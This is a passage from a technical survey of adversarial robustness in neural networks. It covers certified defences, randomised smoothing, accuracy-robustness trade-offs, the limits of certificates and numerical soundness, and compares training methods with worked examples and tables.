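|---|---|---|---|---|
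| 5 | 55% | 64% | 73% | 12 |
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| 20 | 70% | 99% | impossible | 3 |

As with Gaussian noise, a program has to estimate the share from samples and use a lower confidence bound. Masking more words certifies more replacements but leaves the classifier with fewer words to read. Five words may be enough to identify the topic of a long article, but they are rarely enough to answer a question that depends on its details.

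Random deletion also covers inserted words, which the masking argument doesn't, because masking leaves every word in its place and an insertion shifts all the later ones. Suppose each word is deleted independently with probability p. Two texts that differ by r insertions, deletions or replacements become identical once at most r words are removed from each, so the edits can lower the vote share by at most 1 − pʳ. With p = 0.9, the method can certify up to six edits in a text of any length. With p = 0.99 the limit rises to 68, but only about ten words of a 1,000-word document remain.

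The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Inserting "not" is one edit and can reverse the correct answer, while a faithful paraphrase may change every word. A certificate for one edit therefore guarantees the same prediction under some edits that should change it, and doesn't cover many paraphrases that should leave it unchanged.

### RobustVLA: a gradient penalty for robot policies

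A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, added two penalties to the reinforcement learning used to fine-tune such a model. The first resembles the Jacobian penalty for classifiers:

E[ min(‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖², G) ].

Here π(a|s) is the probability the model assigns to action a given input s, and G limits the penalty for any one example. The second penalty discourages large changes in the average action between successive versions of the model.

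Zhang and colleagues computed the gradient with respect to the embeddings produced by Llama-2, the language model inside their base model, OpenVLA-OFT, because computing it with respect to the pixels would take too much memory. The penalty therefore does not directly control the steps between the camera image and those embeddings. Fine-tuning took about 24 hours on one GPU and trained only a small set of added weights. They do not state the size of the whole model.

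The penalty measures the slope of the log probability, not of the action. If a policy draws an action from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and the same standard deviation τ for every input s, the squared gradient of the log probability, averaged over actions, is ‖∇μ(s)‖²/τ². Training could reduce the penalty by making the mean action less sensitive to the input or by making the actions more random, though the reward discourages actions too random to complete the task.

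The tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks in four groups, with 50 new starting situations per task. One set of tests shifted, rotated, recoloured, or partly covered or erased the camera images. Another added Gaussian noise to the robot's actions, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A third combined image rotation with action noise of standard deviation 0.1. The table gives average success rates. RobustVLA started from the trained weights of RIPT-VLA, an earlier reinforcement-learning method. The last column adds a schedule that adjusts the training noise to the model's success rate.

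| Test | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | RobustVLA | RobustVLA with schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 80.6% | 80.8% | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Action noise | 53.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% | 54.7% |
| Rotation and action noise | 69.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.1% |

The gains are modest. On altered images, most of RobustVLA's improvement over RIPT-VLA was on rotated (79.0% to 82.6%) and shifted (39.5% to 42.1%) images. In the combined test, the penalties without the schedule added only half a percentage point, and the schedule added another 3.4 points. RobustVLA was also trained with noisy images and actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the gradient penalty. In a separate test on one group of tasks, removing either penalty lowered the success rate.

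All of these disturbances were random. A rotation of up to 30 degrees is much larger than the changes in the usual adversarial tests, but nobody chose it to make the robot fail, so the results do not measure robustness to attack.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much expected reward the policy loses compared with an expert. For noisy observations, it is proportional to

H·L_rew·L_dynᴴ·(e + λε),

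where H is the number of steps, L_rew and L_dyn are the Lipschitz constants of the reward and of the robot's environment, e is the initial difference from the expert, ε is the size of the observation error and λ limits the policy's slope. If L_dyn is 1.1, the factor L_dynᴴ is already about 190 million after 200 steps.

The theorem requires a λ that holds for every input. This penalty does not provide one, and neither does the Jacobian penalty for classifiers. RobustVLA therefore gives no certificate for any image, action or task. The evidence for its robustness is its measured success rates in simulation.

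## Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Most methods for making a network robust lower its clean accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 13 percentage points and IBP training by about 43.

There are four possible causes:

- **The task.** There may be no classifier that is both accurate and robust.
- **The data.** Such a classifier may exist, but learning it may take more examples than anyone has.
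- **The network.** It may be too small to represent such a classifier.
- **The method.** The training method may fail to find the classifier, or the proof technique may rule it out.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), an early comparison of 18 ImageNet models, reports that more accurate models were generally less robust. A pattern across existing models cannot show what caused it.

### Features that are accurate but fragile

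*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which a classifier cannot become robust without losing accuracy. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

If d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time.

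An ℓ∞ attacker who can change each feature by 2η = 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The sign of their average is then correct only 0.13% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can have the best of both. Suppose an input has label 1 and a strong feature of 1, and the attacker has shifted its weak features. It is now indistinguishable from a clean input with label −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong. An attacker can create this situation from 95% of the positive inputs, but it arises naturally for only 5% of the negative ones. A classifier that answers −1 gets the 5% right and loses the 95% under attack. In general, a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

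(0.95/0.05)·δ = 19δ.

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the task.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, looked for similar features in CIFAR-10. They divided the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained ordinary networks on some of the components:

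| Components kept | Share of variance | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049 to 3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

With only components 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 kept, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains directions that are useful for classification but too small to survive an attack. Components 17 to 512 may still hold enough information for a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

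### Overlapping classes

Some inputs have no certain label. A blurred photograph might show a cat or the back of a dog, so even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong about such images. The Bayes error is the error rate of that best possible classifier.

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, used this idea to derive limits on robust accuracy. Their main definition counts an input as robust only if the prediction matches every label that could occur in the perturbation ball. Suppose a tenth of all inputs are cats with probability 90% and dogs with probability 10%, and the rest have only one possible label. The best classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs overall, but by this definition its robust accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Ordinary certified accuracy is less strict because it compares the prediction only with the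 label of the original input.

Zhang and Sun estimated an upper limit of 67.49% on certified accuracy for CIFAR-10. They compared it with the best published result at the time, 62.84%, which SABR achieved at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. Among the later ReLU networks discussed above, AD-CERT has the best result at that radius, 65.20%, which is still below the estimated limit.

This limit is still weak. Zhang and Sun estimated the class distributions by placing a smooth bump around each training image, so the estimated overlap between classes depends on the width of the bumps. Their formula for ordinary certified accuracy can also count avoidable errors. It spreads each input evenly over its perturbation ball, finds the boundary where the most likely class changes, and counts every input within the perturbation radius of that boundary as an error.

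Suppose negative inputs lie evenly between −3 and −1, positive inputs lie evenly between 1 and 3, and the radius is 1. The sign of the input gives the correct class throughout every ball, so robust accuracy can be 100%. But after the spreading step, an eighth of the probability lies within 1 of the boundary at 0, so the formula gives an unavoidable error of 12.5%.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) considers a weaker requirement that allows a small share of the changes in the ball to alter the prediction. The limit from class overlap then corresponds to a much smaller ball, so this kind of robustness can reduce accuracy by less.

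### What separated classes show

If classes overlapped heavily, some images from different classes should be very close together. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distances between such images in four datasets. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

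| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual radius in their tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |

The figures leave out a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy ones. Every distance is more than twice the radius, so no two balls from different classes overlap. This is true of MNIST even at the larger radius of 0.3.

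Yang and colleagues then proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can remain perfectly accurate when an attacker moves inputs by at most r. This classifier chooses the class whose nearest possible member is closest to the input. A moved input is at most r from its own class and at least r from every other, so the prediction remains correct. The distance to each class also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation of 0.212 would allow r = 0.106, or about 27/255.

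Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off results from current training methods and is not inherent in these image tasks. But their proof assumes that every possible member of each class is known. In practice only the training images are known, and the one nearest to a new image may belong to the wrong class. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on new images.

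In the fragile-features task, a sample can easily pass the separation test even though no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on new inputs. Among 50,000 inputs drawn with d = 10,000, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 4.4 apart in ℓ∞, over 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. The distance is this large because at least one of the 10,000 random features nearly always differs a lot between two inputs.

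Human vision is better evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert point out that people are usually accurate on image tasks and unaffected by small perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore.

### When the data are too few

Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it can take more examples than learning one that is only accurate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple task with Gaussian data, whatever the training algorithm or model. According to Prach and Lampert, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier for that task, but learning one that is robust at ℓ∞ radius ε takes at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, where d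 is the input dimension.

A similar task shows why. The two classes have centres θ and −θ, where each of the 10,000 entries of θ is 1 or −1. Each example is its class's centre with noise of standard deviation 5 added to every entry. A simple classifier multiplies each training example by its label, averages the results into a vector w, and predicts the label of a new example x from the sign of w·x.

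Trained on one example, this classifier correctly labels over 99.9% of clean inputs. However, w is mostly noise, and an attacker can exploit every entry. At ε = 0.5, the attack lowers a typical score of 10,000 by about 20,000, so almost every prediction is wrong. Averaging ten examples removes enough noise to raise robust accuracy to about 99.5%.

Prach and Lampert constructed a task with a much larger gap. For a training set of 50,000, each input has 22 features equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) combinations. A 23rd feature equals the label times a tiny number δ. A classifier that uses only this feature has 100% clean accuracy, but a change of δ can set the feature to zero. A robust classifier must therefore compute the label from the other 22 features, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of their combinations. On average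 over all possible rules, any learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for each rule.

These tasks prove that a shortage of data can cause the gap, but they don't show how much data image classification needs. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) notes that the size of the gap depends on how the data are distributed.

Experiments on images also suggest that more training data helps. Prach and Lampert found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 5% with each doubling of the training set, the result that Brau and colleagues cite. They kept total training computation constant by training longer on smaller sets. Increasing only the computation helped much less.

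Adversarially trained networks also do worse on new images than on training images. One of the CIFAR-10 networks that Yang and colleagues tested classified about 93% of training images correctly under attack, but only 44% of test images. Dropout reduced such gaps and raised the robust accuracy of their best method, TRADES, from 48.58% to 52.32% with almost no change in clean accuracy. The attack used only ten PGD steps, so these robust accuracies may be too high.

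Generated images had a larger effect on LipNeXt, raising its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at least 6 percentage points and its clean accuracy by about 3. New information may not explain all of the gain, since a generative model also learns from existing photographs.

More data does not necessarily close the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce, but reduced it with the full training set. Ordinary networks also benefit from extra data, and they can use fragile features that robust networks have to ignore.

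### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A network with about as many parameters as training examples can usually fit them. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes far more. If a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

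√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits. Keeping the constant near 1 therefore takes on the order of nd parameters. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The labels contain noise, so even the best function of the input cannot predict them exactly. Without noise, a small model might already contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that a function with Lipschitz constant L stays within about L/√d of its average on most inputs. Gaussian data and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
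- The parameters are not extremely large, and the model's output changes smoothly with them.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of 1 and −1. Isoperimetry prevents a smooth function from being near 1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the chance that the fixed function fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². A model with n(d + 1) parameters is enough to fit the labels smoothly, because it can place a smooth bump at each training point.

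For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller effective dimension for images, since real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. They therefore estimate that good robust models for ImageNet need at least 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, though they call this highly speculative. The largest LipNeXt model has two billion parameters.

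The proven bound is far too weak to support such thresholds. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) derives it with explicit constants:

L ≥ (ε/512)·√(nd/(cQ)).

Here ε is how far the squared training error falls below the noise level, and c is 1 for Gaussian inputs scaled to a typical length of 1. Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term. For CIFAR-10's n and d, with ε at its maximum of 1, the bound exceeds 1 only if Q is below about 590, which excludes only networks with fewer than 600 parameters. The law shows how the required network size grows with the data, but not what size a real dataset requires.

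*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the result to data without isoperimetry. All these theorems concern fitting the training data, not accuracy on new inputs. Prach and Lampert trained a 1-Lipschitz network that had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at ℓ2 radius 1, but performed much worse on test images. The network was therefore large enough for the available data. Prach and Lampert expect larger networks to help once there is much more data.

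### Lipschitz limits and the loss temperature

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not limit which decision boundaries it can have. Dividing all the scores of a network with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proved that if two classes are a positive distance apart, some 1-Lipschitz network classifies them without error. The ideal score is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, which makes every certificate exact.

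A 1-Lipschitz network also reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, so the Lipschitz constraint did not prevent it from learning a very complicated boundary.

Training may still choose a less accurate boundary because of the loss. With two classes, Béthune and colleagues use

ln(1 + exp(−τ·y·f(x))),

where f is the score, y is 1 or −1, and τ is the inverse of the temperature t in the earlier loss for Lipschitz networks. A small τ therefore keeps rewarding larger margins on easy inputs, sometimes at the expense of correcting errors.

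In a one-dimensional example, half of the data are positives, all at 4. Of the negatives, 90% are at 0 and 10% are at 5. Since f is 1-Lipschitz, its scores at 4 and 5 can differ by at most 1. For τ = 1, minimising the loss gives f(4) ≈ 1.7 and f(5) ≈ 0.7, so f misclassifies the negatives at 5. For τ = 10, the scores are about 0.62 and −0.38, and f classifies every input correctly.

| | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
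|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 100% |
| Certified at radius 0.3 | 95% | 100% |
| Certified at radius 0.5 | 95% | 95% |
| Certified at radius 1 | 95% | 45% |

In this example, a classifier can be robust at radii below 0.5 without losing accuracy. Scores of 0.5 at 4 and −0.5 at 5 would certify every input up to that radius, and training with a hinge loss with margin 0.5 would produce them. At larger radii, the balls around 4 and 5 overlap, so no classifier can be correct throughout both. Part of the trade-off is then unavoidable, and τ determines which inputs lose accuracy or robustness.

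Changing the loss has a large effect on real images too. Using the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert reached 93.2% clean accuracy with one loss and 61.7% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 with another. The architectural restriction therefore did not keep clean accuracy low.

### Which causes the evidence supports

The clearest evidence that the training method itself can reduce accuracy comes from tests that use the same task, data and network. In Mao and colleagues' tests at 8/255, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack was close to the IBP network's certified accuracy, although the two figures measure different things. The IBP network's clean accuracy was 30 percentage points lower than the adversarially trained network's. Most of that loss must come from requiring interval proofs, which are inexact even for simple functions such as |x|.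 Similarly, the dimension limits of randomised smoothing apply to certificates based on class probabilities and do not rule out robust classifiers.

Better tuning can improve both clean and certified accuracy. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned SABR on Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points and certified accuracy by about 8. Tuning on the test set probably inflated these gains, but earlier SABR networks clearly hadn't reached a limit set by the task.

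The evidence for data is nearly as strong, at least for small ℓ2 radii on CIFAR-10. The evidence for network size is mixed. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, a larger LipNeXt did better at a radius of 36/255 but worse at 108/255. On ImageNet, which has far more images, results kept improving as LipNeXt grew. A bigger network seems to help mainly when there is enough data to train it.

With generated data and 512 million parameters, a single LipNeXt network reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. Its clean accuracy is close to the 93.2% that Prach and Lampert obtained by giving up certified accuracy. Much of the earlier trade-off at this radius was therefore avoidable.

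The task itself probably accounts for some of the remaining accuracy loss. The component experiments show that CIFAR-10 has useful features that robust classifiers cannot use, but they do not show how much accuracy a robust classifier would still lose with unlimited data. Certified accuracy is still far lower for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, and the results so far do not show how much of this is due to the task and how much to weaknesses in current methods.

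## What a certificate leaves unprotected

A wrong prediction can still receive a certificate. Certified accuracy excludes such predictions, but a network in use has no labels to identify them. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet tests on unattacked images, about one in eight predictions with a full smoothing certificate at ℓ2 radius 0.5 was wrong.

Suppose the correct class at A = (1, 0) and everywhere near it were negative. The example network would still give A a score of 1 and a valid certified radius of 0.5, but its prediction would be wrong everywhere within that radius. A more confident wrong prediction would have a larger certified radius. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) also certifies the confidence score, but it doesn't guarantee that the confidence matches the chance of being correct.

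On ordinary images, a large certified radius is still some evidence that the prediction is correct. In the same ImageNet tests, 80% of the predictions certified at radius 0.14 were correct, compared with 90% at radius 0.75. An attacker can create inputs that don't follow this pattern.

### The received input and the original

In benchmarks, each certificate covers a ball around an original test image. A system in use may receive an input that someone has already altered, in which case the certificate covers a ball around the altered input.

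Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, explain what such a certificate guarantees. (ℓp is the general name for norms such as ℓ2 and ℓ∞.) If the received input is certified at radius ε and the attacker changed the original by at most ε, the original lies inside the certified ball. The network therefore gives both inputs the same prediction, and the attack has not affected the answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the network may also misclassify the original. The system also has to assume that the attacker's change was at most ε, because it cannot check this from the received input.

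A system could refuse to answer whenever the received input has no certificate at ε, but an attacker can then cause refusals. Moving A by 0.4 to (0.6, 0) leaves the prediction positive but reduces the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.1, so a system that required a radius of 0.4 would reject the altered input.

A change of length r reduces a margin certificate by at most r. If a system answers only when the input it receives is certified at ε, the original input therefore needs a certificate at 2ε to guarantee an answer after a change of length ε. The largest LipNeXt network for CIFAR-10 has a certified accuracy of 81.7% at 36/255 and 68.6% at 72/255. If a system used this network and required certificates at 36/255, it would be guaranteed to answer correctly under attacks of that size for 68.6% of the test images, not 81.7%.

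### Why a certificate cannot detect tampering

Checking for small certificates can miss altered inputs. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just across the decision boundary, where certificates are close to zero, but a larger change can carry an input well into the wrong class's region, where certificates can be larger.

Moving the input from B = (−1, 0) to A changes the network's prediction from negative to positive. The margin formula gives a radius of 0.5 at both points. Both certificates are still valid, because the move has length 2, which is larger than either radius.

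*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) shows the same effect on image classifiers. The attack changed each image by more than its certified radius, but the changes were hard to see. The proofs were still correct, but the classifiers gave the altered images the wrong class with a large certified radius.

Such changes are possible because ℓ2 length is a poor measure of visibility. If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1/255, a single brightness level, the total change has an ℓ2 length of √3072/255, or about 55/255. This is larger than the usual certified radius of 36/255. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the same change to each value gives a length of 1.52.

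A detector that accepted every input with a large certificate would accept some altered images and reject unaltered images that lie near a decision boundary.

### Does certification make a system secure?

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They object mainly that clean and attacked inputs can both have certificates. They add that papers rarely compare the time and memory that different kinds of certificate need, so practitioners have little basis for choosing one. They also fear that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections.

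The paper supports these claims with two short theorems and earlier research, not new experiments. The first theorem states that a certificate may belong to a correct or an incorrect class. The second shows how to convert between norms, for example with the factor √d between ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Cullen and colleagues write that an attacker who uses another norm can negate any certificate. This is overstated, because their second theorem implies that a smaller ball remains protected in the other norm.

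In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates can help attackers. A certificate rules out adversarial examples near an input, so a search can skip that region. Their attack, which used this information, produced the smallest adversarial examples 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%. These examples lie outside the certified balls, so the guarantees still hold. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users, but an attacker who has the network's weights can compute the certificates.

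The claim about users has the weakest evidence, because it relies on a comparison with research on privacy guarantees rather than on a study of people who use certified classifiers.

Their proposals take the form of open research questions:

- Organisations should treat a certificate as one signal within a wider system of risk management.
- Researchers should compare methods on the same hardware and code, as the annual verification competition does for verifiers.
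- Tests should use data that resemble the intended application and explain what a radius means there. A radius of 2 may contain many other clean images or none.
- Certificates should cover more norms and more types of model.
- Developers should build an open, audited code library like OpenDP, a project for differential privacy.

Mangal and colleagues, writing two years earlier, make the strongest case for the other side. Unlike accuracy under attack, certified accuracy limits the damage from every attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. Others can check the proof, and the finite test set adds only ordinary sampling error. For 10,000 images not used in training or tuning, this error is at most 1.9 percentage points with 99.9% confidence, by a standard inequality. The bound applies to new images from the same source, provided the correct label stays the same throughout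 each ball.

They also argue that nobody can write an exact formula for "looks the same to a person". If a second network judged similarity, an attacker could fool both networks. They regard robustness in an ℓp ball as a minimum requirement, though they acknowledge that few organisations have adopted certified defences.

The two papers agree on the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant if the attacker stays within the bound, so the dispute is largely about how often anyone can rely on that condition. Relying on it is reasonable when something outside the network limits the change, such as a sensor with a known maximum error, but much less reasonable when an attacker can submit any image.

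Cullen and colleagues suggest that users can rely only on the absence of a certificate. But a missing certificate doesn't prove that an input is vulnerable, because a robust input can lack one when the bounds are too loose.

### Changes outside the ball

Many ordinary changes to an image fall far outside the usual certified balls. If the left half of a CIFAR-10 image is black and the right half is white, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 96 colour values by the maximum amount, for an ℓ2 length of √96 ≈ 9.8, about 70 times the radius of 36/255. A small rotation can have a similar effect. A sticker covering 5 × 5 pixels can produce a change of length 8.7. Mangal and colleagues list physical attacks that used eyeglasses, T-shirts and patches on road signs.

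Training a network to resist small input changes can make it more accurate under some larger changes and less accurate under others. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with noise and found that it became more accurate on corrupted images on average, but less accurate on images with fog or low contrast. Noise training is also used to prepare base classifiers for randomised smoothing, but they tested the network without smoothing, so the results don't show how a certified classifier would perform. Mangal and colleagues cite studies in which ℓp robustness improved resistance to other changes, but they do not measure this themselves.

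Certified accuracy is measured on a test set, so it may not hold when the data shift, for example to photographs from a new camera or a new country. The proof for each individual input remains valid. Cullen and colleagues point out that the standard image sets lack the variety needed to predict performance elsewhere.

### Certificates for other kinds of change

A certificate can cover any change that has an exact mathematical description. For rotations, the program replaces the ball with a range of angles. It can then either bound each pixel's value over that range and pass the bounds through the network, or apply random transformations and adapt the smoothing argument. Mangal and colleagues cite examples of both approaches.

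To resist patches, a classifier can take a vote over narrow strips of the image. Suppose it labels a CIFAR-10 image 32 times, each time using a four-pixel-wide strip that starts at a different column and wraps around at the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches only eight of the strips. Each affected vote can move from the leading class to its rival, so the lead can fall by at most 16. If one class leads by 26 votes to 6, no patch of that width can change the result. The program counts all 32 votes, so the certificate has no sampling error.

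*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) lists methods for patches and for changes to a few pixels. For text, Brau and colleagues describe a Lipschitz certificate based on edit distance that gives the number of edits from one pass through the network.

Each certificate covers only the changes in its description. A proof for rotations of up to 10 degrees does not cover a rotated image with a sticker on it. Fog and new kinds of data are even harder to cover, because it is difficult to describe all the possible images exactly.

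### Rounding errors

Most robustness proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers usually round the result of each operation, so the order of operations can change the final result. In the standard 64-bit format, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel processors may also change the order between runs.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found that, because of rounding, some inputs inside certified balls changed the prediction, even with linear classifiers, for which the distance formula is exact. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) reports similar failures for complete verifiers.

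As a fix, Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the interval always contains the exact value. For randomised smoothing, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) gives a method that remains valid despite rounding and adds negligible computation for image classification.

Bounds that are correct for a network computed in exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) constructed networks whose behaviour depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the behaviour of some deployed version. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, because the verifier still analyses a different function from the one the computer runs. They mention a possible solution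 in fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep rounding errors within known limits.

Programming mistakes can also invalidate certificates. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two such mistakes and a rounding problem in the program released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced GloRo training. For an MNIST network altered to expose one mistake, the program reported 98.42% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, from a test set of 10,000.

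They wrote a replacement in Dafny, a language that checks a mathematical proof of the code. The replacement uses exact fractions and calculates Lipschitz bounds that cannot be too low. The proof assumes that the network's scores are also exact, and they acknowledge that some floating-point problems remain.

### Statistical mistakes in randomised smoothing

The usual 0.1% chance of a wrong smoothing certificate applies to one test with a sample size chosen in advance. If 100,000 noisy copies are not enough to certify an input, drawing more and testing again can raise the chance of error because, as Voráček explains, the first test has already used up the permitted error. Each new test at the same level can add another 0.1%, so ten tests can bring the total to 1%.

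One fix is to divide the permitted error among a fixed number of tests. An earlier method by Horváth and colleagues allowed four sample sizes and gave each a quarter of the total.

Voráček's confidence sequences allow any number of tests. In one version, the program tests only when the sample has doubled, and the k-th test gets a share

1/(k(k + 1))

of the permitted error. The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1. To decide whether CIFAR-10 images were robust at ℓ2 radius 0.5, this version needed 635 noisy copies per image on average, compared with 1,976 for the four-test method. A second version, based on a betting argument, needed 531.

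Applying the smoothing theorem outside its assumptions also produces false certificates. Choosing the noise level freely for each input is one such mistake, which dual smoothing corrects. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample to a published method that did this. For CIFAR-10 and a top-class probability of 0.99, the usual kind of proof works only if the noise levels at two inputs within the certified radius differ by less than 4%.

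## The methods side by side

All the training methods covered so far limit how much a network's scores change when its input moves a short distance. For a network with a single score m, moving from x to x + δ changes the score by

m(x + δ) − m(x) = ∫₀¹ ∇m(x + tδ)·δ dt,

which adds up the slope along the path. The methods control different parts of this sum:

- A Jacobian penalty limits the slope at the start of the path, where t = 0.
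- Noise training limits the slope on average, over random steps around each training input.
- Adversarial training limits the total change along the worst path that an attack finds.
- IBP training limits a bound on the total change along every path inside a box around each training input.
- A Lipschitz constraint limits the slope everywhere, including far from the data.
- Randomised smoothing limits the slope of Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability under noise to 1/σ everywhere, whatever the network.

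In the example network, the output has zero slope along the first half of the straight path from B = (−1, 0) to the boundary at (0, 1), so a penalty applied at B does not affect the steep part.

### Guarantees and costs

An ordinary training step uses one forward and one backward pass per image. The table lists how many passes each method adds to these, counting forward and backward passes separately.

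| Method | Guarantee | Norm | Extra training passes | Passes per input in use | Largest setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training | none | none in particular | 0 | 1 | ImageNet |
| Loss-gradient penalty | none | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 3 | 1 | ImageNet, Swin-B |
| Adversarial training | none | ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 2 per attack step | 1 | ImageNet, Swin-L |
| Lipschitz constraint | certain | mostly ℓ2 | 0, plus work on the weights | 1, certificate included | ImageNet, 2 billion parameters |
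| IBP | certain | ℓ∞ | about 4 | 1, plus about 2 for an IBP certificate | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
| SABR, MTL-IBP and relatives | certain, after verification | ℓ∞ | 2 per attack step, plus 2 to 4 | 1, plus up to 1,000 seconds of verification | ImageNet at 64 × 64 |
| Randomised smoothing | small chance of error | mostly ℓ2 | 0 with noise training, 86 with SmoothAdv | 100 to 10,000 to predict, 2,000 to 100,000 to certify | ImageNet, diffusion model and large transformer |

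"Certain" here assumes exact arithmetic and correct software. The counts for interval bounds are estimates because the centre and half-width each need roughly one forward and one backward pass. The SmoothAdv figure is for four noise draws and ten attack steps.

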